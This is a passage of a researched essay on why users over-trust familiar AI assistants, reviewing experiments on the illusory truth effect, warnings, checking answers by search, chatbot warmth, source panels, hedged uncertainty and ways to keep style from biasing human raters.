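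Bansal and colleagues found that the training methods of the time did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which lets a developer balance overall accuracy against compatibility. Users probably find it harder to learn where an assistant that answers questions on any subject makes errors than where a classifier does, and so harder to relearn this after an update.

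Automatic switching between models can mislead a user even if no model ever changes. If one model handles the letting agent's spreadsheets and another handles her legal questions, the model that has long given her working formulas won't be the one answering her question about notice periods.

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simple software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants could choose between the old version and an updated one, having been warned that updates could make the agent worse. Participants still leaned towards believing that their corrections had helped. They judged updates more accurately after watching both versions on a grid chosen to maximise the difference between the versions' scores.

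These participants had given the corrections themselves, so they had a reason for optimism that ChatGPT users don't have when OpenAI updates the system. But Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

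## What helps people judge an assistant by its accuracy?

A remedy that only lowers trust can do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 answers the letting agent gets are right, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If a warning cuts these rates to 80% and 50%, she rejects 19 additional right answers for each additional wrong one. A better remedy would widen the gap between the two rates. Some measures have done this in experiments, usually by giving people evidence about a particular answer or getting them to use what they already know. But the experiments tested repeated statements or AI advice in general, so expecting the same results with a familiar style is an extrapolation.

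### Asking whether a claim is true

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested whether repeating a statement does less to make it seem true if people judge its truth when they first see it. In the first experiment, 103 people rated 60 statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of those 60 and 60 new ones. The false statements contradicted facts that many people know. People who had first rated interest gave repeated falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.85 on a six-point scale and new ones 2.69, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Those who had first rated truth gave them 2.69 and 2.74, so repetition no longer made the falsehoods seem truer.

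This protection depended on knowing the right answer. In two later experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a quiz at the end showed which facts each student knew. Students who had first rated the statements for truth did not find a repeated falsehood more believable if they knew the right answer, for example that deer meat is called venison, not veal. If they didn't know the fact, repetition still raised their truth ratings, by 0.49 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.43 in the other. Among students who had first rated how interesting the statements were, the effect for unknown facts was 0.38 in both experiments, so judging truth first gave no protection when students didn't know the fact.

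The letting agent might therefore catch an error about the region she knows by asking herself whether the answer is true. In the new region, asking this would help only if it led her to check the statute. These experiments can't show whether it would, because they tested what people could recall, and the researchers excluded a participant who reported looking up answers.

*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* extended the main result to news headlines, and *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found that it held whether people saw much advertising or little. In their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues estimated the average effect of repetition at 0.10 standard deviations after an initial truth judgement, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task. They think the protection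 wears off after about two days. Brashier and colleagues' last experiment still found it after two days for facts that students knew, but a single truth judgement shouldn't be expected to protect people for months.

### Warning people

Warnings about repetition have worked less consistently. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told people about the truth effect and asked them to avoid it. In their first experiment, the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added comprehension questions and reminders, and the effect shrank but did not disappear.

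Calio (2019), in *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, a German dissertation on the truth effect, combined a warning with a cash reward for accuracy. The effect again shrank but did not disappear. A statistical model of the answers suggested that warned people relied less on how easy a statement felt but no more on what they knew. A warning may therefore weaken a bad reason for believing something without giving people a better one. Money alone seems to do even less. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, found that paid participants took longer over their judgements but were no more accurate.

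Timing may explain some of the differences between studies of warnings. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) report in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that the truth effect was more than twice as large among people who got no warning as among people who were told, before they first saw the statements, that some were false. The early warning still made a difference three to six days later. Warning people only when they judged the statements had no detectable influence. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings at either stage, but they compared studies that differed in many other ways, while Jalbert and colleagues varied the warning within their own experiments.

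Specific information helps more than a general caution. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, when people first encountered a statement with signs that it was false, they later rated it as slightly less true than new statements. Feedback and an unreliable source were among the strongest signs, while plain "false" labels had no reliable effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which general warnings about AI's fallibility lowered people's overall trust in the system but did not stop them relying on particular misleading articles. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reports that people found unfamiliar statements more credible among obviously true ones than among obviously false ones, even after a warning. Similarly, an assistant's plainly correct answers about spreadsheets may make its answers about law seem more credible.

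Explaining how language models work seems to have a limited effect too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 604 people watched either a short video about language models or no video, then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant. They agreed with the assistant between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Agreement was 85% when the assistant's answer was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people whose video had explained that models predict the next word, agreement with self-contradictory answers was 57%. These people may have read more critically, but the self-contradictory answers were right as often as the consistent ones, so rejecting them was not necessarily better judgement.

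### A search engine one click away

Checking an answer should work better than worrying about it, and most assistants now appear on the same screen as a search engine. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether being able to check helps people judge a chatbot's accuracy. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button beside the chatbot opened search results, and participants could use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

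Many people still accepted wrong answers. Checking was mostly a fixed habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opening any. People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check outside sources. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to trust people already had, but they measured trust after the task. Catching the chatbot in several errors might well have lowered the trust that some participants reported. One participant did describe an attitude formed beforehand: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." This is similar to the letting agent's attitude, though such trust could come from a good record as easily as from a familiar style.

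Opening more web pages did not predict better answers, probably in part because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflicted and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. A fact stated on a government website, such as a notice period, should be easier to check. People who consulted other AI tools scored higher on average, but they scored no higher on the questions where they used those tools most, so their higher average may be due to differences between the people rather than to the tools.

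About half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis, friendly phrases and the opening "Amazing question!". The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = 0.03). The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by almost as much, although that increase narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect of a feature unrelated to accuracy. It had no detectable effect on how many questions they got right. Participants had no time to get used to either version, so this is an effect of first exposure to a style.

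### Thinking first

Designers can also make people think before they take an assistant's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people and a simulated AI adviser. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

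Answering first would have a different use for the letting agent. Having to write down a guess would have made it obvious to her that she had no idea what the notice period was in the new region. An experiment could easily measure whether people who notice such a gap in their knowledge then open the statute or just wait for the assistant's answer.

### Showing evidence and doubt

Readers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not tell polished fabrications from true summaries when they had only the text. The researchers also tested a plain "Made with AI" label and a panel beside the text that listed sources and showed how many claims they supported, such as "5/5". The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual).

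| Signal | True summaries | Invented summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Source panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The source panel raised belief in true text and lowered belief in false text. However, the researchers had set it by hand so that it was always correct. The invented summary with a panel was always about matcha, while the true ones were about silk or quantum computing, so the topics may also have contributed to the difference.

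A real panel would need software that could tell which claims were sound, and the team's software could barely do this. They ran it on 200 AI answers, 41 of them wrong. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting supporting sources did not help, partly because popular misconceptions have many of them. Checking whether the model contradicted itself across five attempts did a little better, at 60%. This check reached 92% on questions about recent events, but that set contained only three wrong answers.

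A panel this unreliable could make things worse by putting "5/5" beside a mistake. Chanda and colleagues' physicians mostly gave up correct diagnoses when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also worry that users would stop reading and look for the green bar. If so, the panel would become one more familiar feature that reassures them.

The assistant could instead say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues, who found that long explanations inflate confidence, also tested this. When the wording of the answers reflected the models' internal probabilities, people's confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those models are old, but the wording helped people tell the answers apart, which general warnings fail to do, because it expressed doubt about the doubtful answers.

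How an assistant phrases its uncertainty also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues note that people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it, even though both groups could search the web. If an assistant opened every answer with "I'm not sure, but", regular users would presumably learn to ignore the phrase.

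### Keeping style out of the ratings

Raters don't have to act on the answers they judge, so developers can change the conditions under which raters judge them. The most common precaution is blinding, which hides the models' names but not their styles. Developers could test the blinding by asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If raters guess correctly more often than chance, they are only partly blind.

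Rotating raters between models would deal with familiarity more directly. If every rater spends equal time on the styles of A and B, the familiarity terms in the Bradley-Terry formula should roughly cancel out. Random rotation would also let developers measure the effect of familiarity by comparing raters who had just spent a month on A's answers with raters who had spent it on B's. The proposal is reasonable but so far untested. Rotation can't undo the familiarity that comes from years of using one assistant at home, and raters who keep moving have less chance to learn where a particular model tends to go wrong.

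Some evidence supports rewriting all answers in a common style, but it comes only from the model judges in *Beyond the Surface*. Yazan and colleagues' warm and neutral answers show that researchers can also restyle the same content for people. A rewrite can drop a caveat or correct an error, so someone has to compare the claims before and after. The common style may also resemble one model's more than another's. In a letter of condolence, the wording is much of what the rater should judge, and rewriting would remove it. Adjusting a leaderboard for length and formatting after rating avoids these problems, but raters still see recognisable phrasing.

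Raters could also score facts separately from presentation. The answer about the notice period would then get zero for accuracy and full marks for layout, whereas a single overall score might have given it seven out of ten. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* provides the closest evidence. It studied people who, like raters, assess content for a living. Repetition made false headlines more believable to them, but asking them to consider accuracy when they first saw the headlines protected them from this effect. The study did not involve AI answers, so it supports separate scoring only indirectly.

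Asking separate questions won't help if raters have no way of finding the answers. For example, many of Pombal and colleagues' model judges favoured their own programs even on pass-or-fail questions. Running the program would answer those questions, just as looking up the statute would answer the letting agent's question. Developers also can't easily recruit raters who are immune to repetition. Calio measured the truth effect twice in the same people and found that a person's first score barely predicted their second.

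### What the remedies cost

Judging whether a statement is true is quick. Brashier and colleagues' participants took 5.63 seconds per statement, compared with 4.09 seconds for judging interest. Finding evidence takes longer. Zhang and colleagues' software took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for ordinary chat, and a person reading a statute may take several minutes. Looking for evidence is worth that time when checking a notice period, but not for every line of an email.

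Doubting an assistant can also lead to errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. In a setting with higher stakes, clinicians who ignored valid alerts from a language model also rejected correct output.

A developer could try to prevent familiarity by changing the assistant's style every few months. This would annoy people who value a steady voice, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, and regular users would have to relearn where to find an answer's conclusion and caveats. It might not improve their judgement either, since the new style would be no better a guide to accuracy than the old one. A steady layout could be more useful if the assistant always stated in the same place whether it had looked up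 the current law or answered from memory. The letting agent could then have seen, next to "two months", that the assistant had not looked it up.
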